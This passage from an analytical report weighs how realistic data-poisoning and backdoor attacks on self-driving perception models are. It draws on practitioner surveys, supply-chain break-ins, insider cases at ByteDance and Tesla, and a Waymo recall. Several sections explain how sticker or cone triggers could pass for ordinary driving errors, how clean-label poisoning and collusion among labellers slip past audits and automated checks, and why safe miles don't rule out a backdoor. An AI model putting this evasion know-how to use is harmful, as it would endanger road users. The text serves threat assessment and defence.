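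The criticism also fits the driving papers less well than the field as a whole. Grosse and colleagues name Han and colleagues' attack with traffic cones as one of the exceptions, and the attacks on lidar and on a video world model also worked with small shares of the data. But these are shares of small research datasets. If a developer trains on 10 million clips, even 0.5% is 50,000 clips. So it matters a lot whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or only a certain number of examples, and the experiments on small datasets can't show which.

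Some of the survey's other results suggest that the low figures for access understate the risk:

- Of the respondents whose final training set was closed to third parties, at least 42% still took some of their data from public sources, and 10% took more than three-quarters of it from them. An attacker could alter such data before the company downloaded it.
- Almost half of all respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and only 24.3% said they used no such models. A pretrained model with a backdoor makes it unnecessary to touch the company's own data.
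- The questions covered access by third parties, so the results don't measure what employees could do. It is also unclear whether someone whose annotation vendor handles the data every day would have described it as accessible to a third party.

A large driving developer may be safer than the average respondent in some of these ways. Companies with more mature AI work tended to use less public data, although the correlation was weak (−0.24). One of Waymo's components is built on a pretrained model, Gemini, from its sister company Google. The survey doesn't report automotive answers separately, so it can't confirm that large driving developers are safer. Grosse and colleagues also warn that respondents described their own systems and that real-world threats may be greater than the answers suggest. The results are good evidence that many papers assume too much access, but they reveal little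 about how exposed any particular carmaker is.

### What professionals and students think

A more recent study gives a different impression, but on much thinner evidence. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning, recruited partly at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and partly through a university's alumni network. Of the eight with neural-network experience, five thought an attacker would most likely poison the training data by sending the model large amounts of malicious data. Two chose manipulated inputs and one chose reverse engineering. Five of the 12 had encountered a security vulnerability in their machine-learning projects.

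This fits the earlier interviews with 28 organisations, which also ranked poisoning first, but five people are too few to tell us much about industry. Their answer also fits a system that learns directly from whatever users send it, as Tay did, better than it fits a driving model. In the study, concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. If this also holds in larger groups, the engineers who build the models may be less worried than their colleagues in security.

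Kakkad and colleagues also gave 15 students two hacking exercises. In one, the students had to poison an online bakery's chatbot so that it mistook a popular cookie for another product. In the story, the student works for the bakery, built the chatbot and has access to its training data. The exercise was meant to teach, not to model a real attack, but it gives the attacker the kind of access that sceptics object to, and its story also fairly describes an insider.

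### The middle view: poisoning after a break-in

Some security researchers agree with the sceptics about cost but conclude that, if attackers prefer ordinary methods, the realistic danger is an intrusion into the software supply chain. This chain consists of the outside code, models, data and services that a developer relies on. Poisoning the training data is only one of the things an attacker could do after getting in this way.

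Smith and Ingram (2025), of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, set out the evidence for this view in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They argue that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones for an attacker who already has network access. Their survey follows a model from data collection to deployment and describes what an intruder could change at each stage.

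At the data stage, an intruder could change labels or images. Smith and Ingram consider this stage particularly exposed to suppliers and insiders, because good data is expensive and many organisations buy or download it. A compromised software library could also distort images while preparing them for training, and the stored originals would still look normal. Later, a developer may compress a model to run on a vehicle's smaller computer. Researchers have built models, including object detectors, whose harmful behaviour appears only after compression, so tests on the full-size version would miss it.

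An intruder may not need to alter any training data. Smith and Ingram cite methods for changing a finished model's parameters directly. Apruzzese and colleagues mention an attack that plants harmful behaviour by changing the source code used for training. Inspecting every image and label would not reveal either kind of attack.

The best evidence for the middle view is that criminals have already used some of these routes. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package, "torchtriton", to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, and the standard installation program installed the malicious version instead of the real one. The package sent usernames, system settings and personal files to the attacker. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the model-sharing platform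 Hugging Face. The files could run hidden code when opened, and in early 2025 people were still finding others that exploited the same weakness.

These incidents show that outsiders can get into the machine-learning supply chain, but not that intruders want to plant backdoors in models. The torchtriton package stole information, and the files on Hugging Face attacked the computers that opened them. Smith and Ingram say attackers are shifting from goals such as spreading through a network to manipulating what AI systems do, but their evidence for manipulation comes mostly from research, and they mention autonomous vehicles only in passing.

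However, the possibility of a break-in weakens the evidence from Grosse and colleagues' survey. A respondent who says that outsiders have no access to the training data is describing who has permission to use it, which doesn't rule out a break-in. If intrusion is the main danger, a driving company's exposure depends less on how much public data it uses than on how well it protects its accounts, software packages and storage.

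Raff and colleagues come close to the middle view towards the end of their paper. They make exceptions for governments, financial institutions and companies that supply models to others. They see a realistic threat that a hacker could compromise a supplier and poison its models to affect its customers. A carmaker that buys its perception software from a supplier could be one of those customers.

An intruder might still have a reason to poison the data instead of using a quicker method. A change to a finished model will probably disappear when the developer trains a replacement, but poisoned examples stay in the dataset, so later models may learn the same backdoor. A wrong label also looks like an ordinary mistake. But the attacker has to wait for the next training run and can't be sure that the model will learn the backdoor.

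The middle view also leaves out attacks that need no break-in, such as staging signs for customers' cars to film. Better passwords and safer software packages wouldn't help against these attacks.

### Where the three views disagree

Few people on any side doubt that a poisoned model can misbehave on cue. They disagree about the following questions:

1. What does the lack of known incidents show? Sceptics take it as a sign that attackers have better options. People who consider the threat live reply that a backdoor could look like an ordinary driving error, so nobody might recognise one.
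2. Could an insider or a supplier get enough altered data into a production training set? The middle view depends on this most, and the figures on outsiders' access don't answer it.
3. Would the backdoor survive selection, retraining, distillation and testing? Sceptics doubt that results from small research models carry over to production systems. The other side points out that a test without the trigger can't reveal the backdoor.
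4. Could the attacker do the same harm more cheaply? If a runtime attack or simple vandalism would work as well, few people would bother to poison a dataset.
5. Who would want this attack in particular? A criminal after money and a state preparing for a crisis would put very different values on a fault that stays hidden for months and appears on cue.
6. Does poisoning need defences of its own? On the middle view, ordinary security does most of the work. If poisoned recordings can arrive through normal data collection, developers also need ways to find them in the data or in the trained model.

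## What the absence of known incidents shows

No poisoning attack on a production driving system is known, and sceptics take this as a sign that attackers can't carry one out or don't want to. The strength of this evidence depends on whether anyone would recognise such an attack and whether it would then become public.

### The public record

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue of attacks on AI that Hershkovitz cites for the "Trojan fleet", has 68 case studies in its July 2026 release. None concerns a vehicle. Fifty are exercises, in which researchers or security teams attacked a system to show that they could, and 18 are incidents. Only two of the incidents involve poisoned training data. They affected Microsoft's chatbot Tay and VirusTotal, an online platform for sharing suspicious files.

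The catalogue includes real crimes against AI systems. In one case, two people in China used doctored videos of strangers' faces to get past a tax office's facial recognition, and made $77 million from false invoices. But fraud leaves payment records, which make it much easier to trace than a car misreading a sign. The catalogue also relies partly on case studies volunteered by outsiders. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which helps develop the catalogue, says new submission tools make these easier to propose. A self-driving car company that wanted to keep an attack quiet could choose not to submit it.

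The AI Incident Database's *Autonomous vehicle systems* page covers 11 incidents, including those listed under related companies and people. Nine involve Waymo. In one, a robotaxi hit a cyclist who had been hidden behind a truck, and in another, Waymo cars reportedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. None of the descriptions mentions poisoning, but they mostly cover what the vehicle did and whom it harmed, so they would mention tampered data only if somebody had already found it. The 11 incidents are also a small part of the database, which began with more than 1,000 reports.

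### A recall with no stated cause

Recall files are more detailed. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. It was the company's second recall in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026).

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes 13 events. In six of them, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active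 construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo started installing new software on 16 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

The report attributes the behaviour to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, since a car with the first might detect the cones correctly and still plan a bad path. The form has a separate field for the cause, but it is blank in both the 17 June and 2 July versions that NHTSA published, and there is no field for training data. Waymo may know much more than this, because it said it was restricting freeway driving until it could identify the root causes.

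Nothing in the report suggests poisoning, and an ordinary explanation is far more likely. Construction zones are rare compared with open road and no two look the same, so a model has little to learn from. But if somebody had poisoned the data so that cars ignored a certain arrangement of cones, much as Han and colleagues did with a lane detector, the public report could have looked the same. It covers where the cars went, how many had the faulty software and what the new software was meant to improve, but not whether the model had too few examples, wrong labels or badly set priorities.

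The account also comes from Waymo itself. In a letter to the company, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA acknowledges Waymo's notification and asks it to check the details. Publicly, Waymo said only that it had found "an area of improvement" (Quartz, 2026).

The recall also gives sceptics some support. Waymo noticed both clusters of events and responded to each within about a day, so an attacker who repeatedly triggered a backdoor in one city would probably draw attention quickly, though a single failure might not. The committee's review began nine days after the first event in Phoenix, but only one day after the next five. Waymo may already have been investigating the first event, but a single failure is easier to attribute to bad luck.

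### How a backdoor could pass for an ordinary mistake

Suppose a car drives through a stop sign because a yellow sticker on the sign has triggered a backdoor. The recording shows the sign with its sticker, and that the model classified it as a speed limit sign. An engineer could digitally remove the sticker and run the frame through the model again. If the model now recognises the stop sign, the sticker caused the error. But the result would be the same if the sticker were an adversarial patch, or if the model were clean and its training data had included no signs with a sticker like that.

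To find out which it was, the engineer would have to search the training data for other signs with yellow stickers and check their labels, or test the model with a backdoor-detection method. After a clean-label attack, the labels would all be correct, and the only clue in the data would be an unusually large number of speed-limit signs with yellow stickers. Few companies would probably go to this much trouble after a car missed one sign and nobody was hurt.

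A company could even remove a backdoor without knowing it was there. Waymo's automated loop retrains the model on examples of its own poor driving. If the loop adds the stickered stop sign to the training data with the correct label, the next model may classify such signs correctly, even if nobody investigates why the previous model failed.

A company that discovered the altered labels might well keep quiet, because announcing them would be embarrassing and could encourage imitators. If it caught the poisoning before release, there might not be a recall either, since recalls concern defects in vehicles.

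### How poisoning elsewhere came to light

The two poisoning incidents in MITRE's catalogue became known in ways that probably wouldn't reveal the poisoning of a driving system. Tay, a chatbot Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, used its conversations as training data. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated to feed it racist and abusive language, partly through a "repeat after me" command that made it say whatever they typed. Tay was soon abusing people who hadn't provoked it, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours.

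Tay was vulnerable to poisoning because anyone could talk to it and it learned from what they said almost immediately. The attackers could also see whether they were succeeding. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign for a customer's car to film has none of these advantages. But Tay's openness also made the attack obvious.

The VirusTotal case, which MITRE dates to 2020, was less conspicuous. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. An attacker who remains unidentified had taken one sample, used a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code, and uploaded many of the resulting variants to VirusTotal within a short time, all with the same compile time. Several security companies began classifying the variants as that ransomware, although most of them wouldn't run.

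VirusTotal was vulnerable because strangers could contribute files to a pool that many companies relied on. A self-driving car developer is closer to this position if it uses public datasets or buys labels from outside. McAfee found the poisoning because it could see the uploads. Outsiders can't inspect the private training data of Waymo or Tesla, which makes that data harder to poison but also means that no rival or independent researcher will happen to find evidence of it.

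Propaganda sites aimed at chatbots, such as the Russian-linked network in Hershkovitz's memorandum, also depend on openness, because developers of language models collect public text in bulk. An attacker may only have to publish enough of it. (Some chatbots also search the web while answering, and a false page found this way is closer to a runtime attack than to poisoning.) In one of MITRE's exercises, researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere studied ten large datasets whose publishers supply only a list of web addresses. Some of the domains had expired and were for sale, and a buyer could have replaced part of each dataset with poisoned material. A developer that records its own driving data isn't exposed to this, although a pretrained model that it adapts might be.

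These cases show that people poison AI systems when it is easy, but they are much weaker evidence about systems whose data is hard to reach.

### Incidents that only practitioners knew about

Surveys can pick up attacks that never became public. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. This was an earlier survey than the 2024 one about access to training data. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers sorted their short descriptions as follows:

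| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Runtime attack | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

One of the two poisoning replies mentioned only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other described employees of a partner company who labelled training data and felt that automation threatened their jobs, so they stalled the work or sabotaged the labels, which harmed the models. Neither of the poisoning incidents in MITRE's catalogue matches this account, which suggests that poisoning by insiders happens without reaching the public record, although a few cases, such as the sabotage of AI training at ByteDance, have become public.

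Two of the three runtime attacks involved autonomous vehicles. The respondents described image-recognition errors that led to dangerous planned paths, but they doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose, so these are not confirmed attacks on cars. The cases illustrate how hard it is to tell an attack from a mistake, even for people who work on the system.

Two cases among 139 respondents are too few to give a useful rate. In a random sample, that result would fit a true rate of anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%, but Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities. The survey was in English, and the sample leaned towards richer countries. Up to 35 respondents were academics with no industry experience, which could have made attacks look rarer than they are. Respondents described incidents in a line or two that nobody checked,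 and one mentioned an apparent poisoning that turned out to be a badly configured filter.

More importantly, a survey can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. The labellers' sabotage was noticeable because it made the models worse, which a good backdoor would not do.

### How much silence should change the estimate

Let *p* be the probability, before considering the silence, that somebody has carried out a poisoning attack on a production driving system. Let *d* be the probability that such an attack would be publicly known by now. There are two ways to end up with silence: either an attack happened and stayed hidden, with probability *p*(1 − *d*), or none happened, with probability 1 − *p*. The probability of an attack, given the silence, is therefore

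$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$

Suppose *p* is 10%. If only 20% of attacks become known, silence lowers the probability to 0.08/0.98, or about 8%. If 90% become known, it lowers it to 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. All of these inputs are assumptions, as are the others in this table:

| Probability before considering the silence | If 20% of attacks become known | If 50% become known | If 90% become known |
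|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% |

If few attacks become known, people who disagreed before looking at the record will disagree almost as much afterwards. Much of the argument over the absence of known incidents is therefore about the value of *d*.

One way to estimate *d* is to multiply the chances that somebody notices the failure, traces it to the training data and makes it public. If those chances were 80%, 30% and 50%, *d* would be 12%. These numbers are guesses, but tracing is probably the least likely step, given how little information the Waymo recall provides about causes. The value would also vary a lot between attacks. It is close to zero for a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, but it might be well above 50% if a poisoned model killed several people, because prosecutors and the victims' lawyers would have strong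 reasons to demand the training records.

For a single attack that caused a minor failure, a 20% chance of becoming known seems closer to the truth than 90%. But the absence of known incidents is much stronger evidence against a long series of attacks. If there had been ten attacks, each with an independent 20% chance of becoming known, the probability that all ten would have stayed hidden is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty attacks, it is about 1%. So poisoning of driving systems is unlikely to be common already, though one or two cases could easily have gone unnoticed.

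The calculation also covers only the past. It can't show whether attackers tried and failed or nobody tried, and that difference affects how likely a future attempt is to succeed.

### Why safe miles don't rule out a backdoor

Waymo has reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. For ordinary faults, a record like this is strong evidence. If a fault has the same small chance *r* of occurring in every mile, the probability of getting through *n* miles without it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit at 95% confidence:

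$r \leq \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

A fault that had never appeared in 200 million miles would therefore occur at most about once every 67 million miles.

The calculation assumes that every mile is a fair test of the fault. For a backdoor, the chance of failure per mile is *t* × *s*, where *t* is the chance of meeting the trigger in that mile and *s* is the chance that the car then fails. If the attacker hasn't put up any stickers yet, *t* is zero and the cars can't fail this way, even if *s* is 100%. When the attacker puts a sticker on a sign at a busy junction, *t* rises, and the earlier miles are no evidence that the cars will handle it safely. The recorded miles also come from many versions of the software, and if the poisoned data entered only the latest version, only the miles driven with that version count.

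The miles driven without a known incident are stronger evidence against a backdoor that is also triggered by things resembling its intended trigger. Shuai and colleagues' model was supposed to ignore a delivery rider in yellow, but it also failed 24.6% of the time with a rider in blue. If a fleet met something that similar to the trigger once every million miles and failed at the same rate, it would have 200 encounters and about 50 failures in 200 million miles. A developer would have a good chance of noticing the pattern.

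An attacker can reduce this risk by choosing a trigger that almost never occurs by chance, such as Han and colleagues' odd pair of traffic cones.

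## Whether insiders and suppliers could plant poisoned data

A trigger that almost never occurs by chance is unlikely to enter the training data unless somebody puts it there. An attacker could stage signs for a passing car to record, but the people with the best opportunity already handle the data or supply something built from it. We can learn little about these insiders and suppliers from the survey figures on outsiders' access.

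Self-driving car companies publish little about their internal controls, so the last two columns of this table describe ordinary practice in software development and data labelling, not the rules of any particular company.

| Who | What they could change | Who would probably review it | What record it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Clips, labels, training code and the finished model | Colleagues, who check code more closely than data | Version history and login records |
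| Labellers | Labels on the frames they receive | Other labellers, auditors and automated checks | The account behind each label |
| Suppliers of models or driving software | Anything in the product before delivery | The customer, who can test the product but rarely sees its training data | Training records that stay with the supplier |
| Outside intruders | Whatever the stolen account can change | Whoever reviews the account owner's work | Login records that may point to the wrong person |

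Engineers have the widest access. When an engineer changes important code, a colleague usually has to approve it, and version control records the old code and who replaced it. Data is harder to review. A colleague can read 50 changed lines of code, but if an update adds 200,000 clips, they will probably look at a few samples and some summary statistics.

### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024, TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, dismissed an intern from its commercial technology team. The company accused him of writing and modifying code to attack the team's training jobs in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. According to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*, he denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern.

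By October, people on Chinese social media were claiming the attack had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost ByteDance millions of dollars. ByteDance called this "seriously exaggerated". It also said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*).

ByteDance then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, a small sum for expenses and a public apology. The court awarded it 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, but rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The court also ordered him to forfeit his wages, according to Bloomberg's reading of the judgment, as reported in ifeng's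 *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026).

In a podcast released in October 2026, the intern admitted part of it, saying he had stopped or frozen a colleague's jobs about five times over roughly ten days with a program GPT had helped him write. He said the colleague, another intern, had been shutting down other people's jobs, and he denied wanting the computing power for himself. He called the court's award fair.

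Former colleagues give a very different account, summarised in Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026). Their account is one-sided, and he had not answered it in detail when the article came out. They say the sabotage lasted nearly five months and began in March 2024 with a small image-generation project. Somebody altered training inputs that the team had prepared in advance and kept on shared storage. The altered files passed the routine automatic checks, so the researcher in charge spent weeks looking for mistakes in the training settings. From May to July, a much larger video-generation project had unexplained failures, and engineers worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause.

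The search ended on 30 July, when an engineer examining one faulty machine noticed changes to a standard software library. Apart from the people responsible for the machine, only the intern had logged in to it. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned statement by his accusers, says the search took so long partly because the changes were inside containers, self-contained software environments that the team's version-control system did not track.

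Early reports, including one by the Reuters journalists Mo and Goh, described the target as the training of a large language model. Later accounts contradict this, because both projects they name generated images or video. Neither involved driving data.

We can't tell from the award for breach of contract which version is right, since the intern admits to some interference. If his colleagues are right, the case included data poisoning as well as code tampering, because the altered inputs made the image model worse, which would make it availability poisoning rather than a backdoor.

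The case is worrying for driving companies because a junior person allegedly did this for months while experienced engineers were looking for the fault. They were looking only because training kept failing, and a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact would give them no reason to look. However, this was a research team whose members shared machines and storage, and a company that releases safety-critical software may well keep its production data separate from its interns' experiments. ByteDance's statement that its commercial projects were unaffected is consistent with such separation, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

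### The attempted bribe at Tesla

An outside attacker can try to pay an employee of a self-driving car company. In July 2020, Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, contacted an acquaintance who worked for Tesla in Nevada, where the company makes batteries. Most details of what followed come from an FBI agent's sworn statement in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), which calls Tesla "Victim Company A".

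Kriuchkov entered the United States on 28 July and drove to Nevada on 31 July. He took the employee and some friends to Lake Tahoe and paid for the trip. On 3 August, after an evening in a bar, he told the employee that he worked with a group that would pay the employee $500,000 to put malware on the company's network, from a USB stick or through an email attachment. The group would flood the network with junk traffic to distract the security staff, copy the company's data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid a ransom.

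The employee told the company's security office, which called the FBI. On 7 August, at a meeting the FBI recorded, the employee asked for more money and named the widely reported figure of $1 million. Kriuchkov later said the group had agreed and had cut his own share to $250,000. The judge put the offer at $500,000 and did not address the higher figure, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*.

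The employee then asked for a $50,000 advance, and the group replied that it never paid anyone beforehand. It later promised roughly $10,000 in Bitcoin, but then postponed the project because it was busy with another victim. Cimpanu recounts in *Russian who tried to hack Tesla last summer pleads guilty* that police arrested Kriuchkov at Los Angeles airport on 22 August.

He pleaded guilty in March 2021 to conspiring to damage a protected computer. The US Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* credits the employee's report and the company's quick call to the FBI with stopping the scheme. In May, the judge sentenced him to ten months, which he had nearly finished serving, and ordered him to pay about $14,825 in restitution. The US planned to deport him afterward.

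The plot targeted company secrets, not driving data, but it gives a rough idea of what criminals will offer an insider. The group offered the employee $500,000 to install one program, leave a computer running for six to eight hours, and describe the network's permissions and procedures. Poisoning driving data would probably require more work. The insider might have to find out which clips the developer selects, add altered ones over several weeks, and avoid the checks on them, without any way of knowing whether the finished model had learned the backdoor.

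Any employee the attacker approaches may also report it. If, for illustration, each had an independent 50% chance of reporting it, a plot that needed one insider would go unreported half the time, and a plot that needed three only one time in eight. Because the risk rises with each person approached, an attacker has a strong reason to look for one person with broad access instead of several with narrow access.

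This case is public because it failed. Kriuchkov claimed that the group had recruited employees at several other companies, and that one of them was still working for the victim three and a half years later. He was trying to reassure a nervous recruit, so he may have made this up. If it was true, some successful bribes never became public, and the Tesla case makes bribery look harder than it is.

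### Labellers and the checks on their work

A labeller may sabotage data without being bribed. One respondent to Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey said that some labellers had sabotaged their work because they feared losing their jobs to automation. Labellers of driving data have reason to share that fear. They may also work for a contractor in another country, so the developer may know little about who they are or how the contractor treats them.

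A labeller usually can't alter the pictures, so they can plant a backdoor triggered by a yellow sticker only if they are given pictures of stickered signs. An accomplice could put up the stickers, or the labeller could choose a trigger that already occurs on some signs, such as a common kind of graffiti. Even then, most of the useful frames will go to other people. If a vendor divides its frames at random among 1,000 workers, each worker sees about 0.1% of them, so a labeller who wanted to mislabel 16 stickered signs would need about 16,000 in the whole collection. Parsons and Li altered 16 frames in their lidar experiment, and a production model might need many more. The labeller's chances improve if the vendor hands out whole clips, because one clip may show the same sign in dozens of frames.

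The wrong labels then have to pass quality checks. Vendors commonly combine several checks, which vary widely in how well they would work against someone dishonest.

**Duplicate labelling.** Several people label the same frame, and the majority wins. If three people chosen at random label each frame, and a share *c* of the workforce belongs to the plot, the chance that the plotters win the vote is

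$P = 3c^2(1-c) + c^3$

When three randomly assigned labellers mark each frame and the majority label is kept, colluding labellers who make up 1% of the workforce would hold a majority on about 0.03% of frames. At 10% of the workforce, they would hold one on about 2.8%. A labeller acting alone would never outvote the other two. But triple labelling roughly triples the cost, so a vendor may use it only for a sample or for difficult frames.

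**Audits.** A reviewer checks a random share *a* of the finished labels. The chance that all *n* wrong labels escape review is $(1-a)^n$, assuming the reviewer would recognise each one:

| Share of labels audited | 16 wrong labels | 50 wrong labels | 100 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 44% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |

The table overstates what an audit achieves, because an audit can find a wrong label without revealing that someone planted it. A reviewer who sees one stop sign labelled "speed limit" will probably assume somebody clicked the wrong button, correct it and move on. Sixteen wrong labels among 10,000 add only 0.16 percentage points to a worker's error rate.

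The vendor mixes in test frames whose correct labels it already knows, and removes workers who mislabel too many of them. This works well against careless workers, but a dishonest labeller who mislabels only stop signs with a yellow sticker would pass every test frame that didn't show such a sign.

Automated checks are probably the most serious obstacle for a labeller who wants to poison the data. A model trained on other data also labels each frame, and software flags any disagreement. Developers use these checks to find honest mistakes, but the checks are just as likely to flag a stop sign that someone labelled "speed limit" on purpose. Clean-label poisoning, which alters the images and leaves the labels correct, would avoid this, but labellers don't control the images.

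Labelling platforms normally record which account submitted each label, so a developer that suspects someone can review all of that person's work. A dozen stickered stop signs with the same wrong label would look much more suspicious together than one at a time.

A manager or engineer at the vendor is more dangerous than the person drawing boxes, because they may be able to decide who labels which frames, switch off a check for one batch, or edit the labels between the checks and delivery. A developer could reduce this risk by relabelling a random sample itself and keeping some of its own test items secret from the vendor.

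### Suppliers and the US rule on connected vehicles

A company that supplies a carmaker with a pretrained model or complete driving software could have altered the training data, the training code or the finished parameters. The carmaker would see only the finished product. It can test that product, but its tests will probably not include the input that triggers the planted behavior.

A supplier has a strong commercial reason to keep backdoors out of its product, because a proven one would probably ruin the company. The more plausible culprits are a single employee, an intruder, or a government with power over the supplier. US policy has concentrated on the threat from governments.

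In January 2025, the US Commerce Department finalised a rule restricting certain software and hardware linked to China or Russia in connected vehicles, which exchange data wirelessly with outside systems. The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030, according to Ma (2026), in *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters. The restricted software includes systems for communicating with the outside world and for automated driving, which the rule defines as level 3 and above. The driving-software provisions therefore apply to a robotaxi but not to a car with level 2 driver assistance, whose driver must watch the road.

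The department justified the rule on national security grounds, fearing that a foreign adversary could use connected cars to collect sensitive data or interfere with them remotely. A backdoor in the driving model would be one way to interfere, but the department's argument doesn't depend on poisoning, because a supplier that can update a car's software could send a harmful update.

The rule already affects companies that nobody accuses of sabotage. Ford has asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China. Ford says it develops the car's software in the US but installs it in China, which is enough to require approval. Other carmakers were seeking authorisation for models that had been in US showrooms for years, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). At the start of December 2026, the rule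 was also keeping Americans from buying several foreign electric cars, according to Bea's *This Government Rule Is The Reason Several Foreign-Made EVs Are Banned* (2026).

Congress may go further. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) describes a bill that would add ownership thresholds, which could affect carmakers with headquarters outside China. *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties agreed on legislation in early December. If enacted, it would ban vehicles and connected technology linked to China and other foreign adversaries, with the prohibitions starting to take effect in January 2027.

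The rule is poorly suited to preventing data poisoning. It covers software and hardware in the vehicle, and a label on a training image is neither. An American developer could therefore probably send its frames to a labelling firm in China without breaking the rule, unless the department decided that labelling counts as part of developing the software. The rule also restricts products by origin and doesn't require anyone to look for backdoors. It would make it harder for the Chinese or Russian government to work through a supplier in its own country, but it wouldn't stop either from bribing an engineer in California.

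### Break-ins

An outside intruder who steals an engineer's password can do roughly what that engineer can do, and the login record will show the engineer's name. Companies also forget to close old accounts. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes an engineer in Beijing whose employer had moved his department's files to new servers and told staff they were no longer allowed to use the old ones, but his old login still worked. In September 2024, he used it to open another department's folder, entered a command to delete everything in it, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before the operations staff stopped it, and it affected about 89 terabytes, including AI models and their training data. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal in June 2026.

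A stranger with the same password could have done the same thing. But deleting data is much easier than poisoning it. The engineer didn't need to know what was in the folder, whereas somebody planting a backdoor has to find the right dataset, work out its format, add convincing examples and hope that the next training run uses them. Deletion is also easy to notice, and it still took most of a day to stop. A few hundred altered files wouldn't alert anyone unless the company routinely compared its data with an earlier copy.

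An intruder also has to learn which clips the developer will select, and a long search through the company's systems creates more login records for the security team to notice. AI agents might shorten that search, since they read unfamiliar code and file formats well.

### Would an insider change the code instead?

Raff and colleagues argue that anyone with enough access to poison a model has easier ways to do damage. An engineer who can alter the training data can often edit the driving code or replace the finished model. Neither depends on a network learning the behavior the attacker wants from a few hundred pictures.

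Known cases of sabotage by insiders mostly support them. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes a developer at an Ohio company who lost some responsibilities in a 2018 reorganisation. He planted code that crashed servers, deleted colleagues' profile files and added a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The switch went off when the company put him on leave in September 2019, affecting thousands of people. He was sentenced to four years in prison. The Beijing engineer deleted files. The ByteDance intern admits only to stopping jobs, but his accusers describe changes to code, stored inputs and the parameters of trained models, which suggests somebody tampering with whatever they could access.

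These people left visible damage, which is partly why we know about them. Somebody who wanted a car to fail only when a yellow sticker appeared would want the change to go unnoticed. The Ohio developer's kill switch was a little like a backdoor, because it lay dormant until a particular event triggered it. But it was ordinary code that investigators could read, and he had named it after his initials. A line of driving code that made the car ignore stop signs with yellow stickers would be just as easy to understand, and the version history would show who wrote it.

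An engineer could hide the behaviour better by changing the finished model's parameters, since nobody can read a network's purpose from its millions of numbers, but retraining would probably erase the change. The engineer would also have to get the altered file into the release. Many companies compute a digital fingerprint of a file when they approve it, and a different fingerprint at installation would reveal the swap.

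Altering the data is slower and less certain to work, but the effect can persist after retraining. An engineer could also tamper with the code that loads the training data so that it distorts images before they reach the model, as a compromised software library could. The stored frames would remain clean, but a reviewer could find the change in the code.

So the objection is strong for an engineer who wants revenge or a quick result, and weaker for one who wants a fault that stays hidden through several releases. It hardly matters for a supplier, who can choose any of these methods before the customer sees the product. It doesn't apply to labellers, who can't touch the code or the finished model. But they can only add wrong labels, which are the easiest kind of poisoning for a developer to catch.

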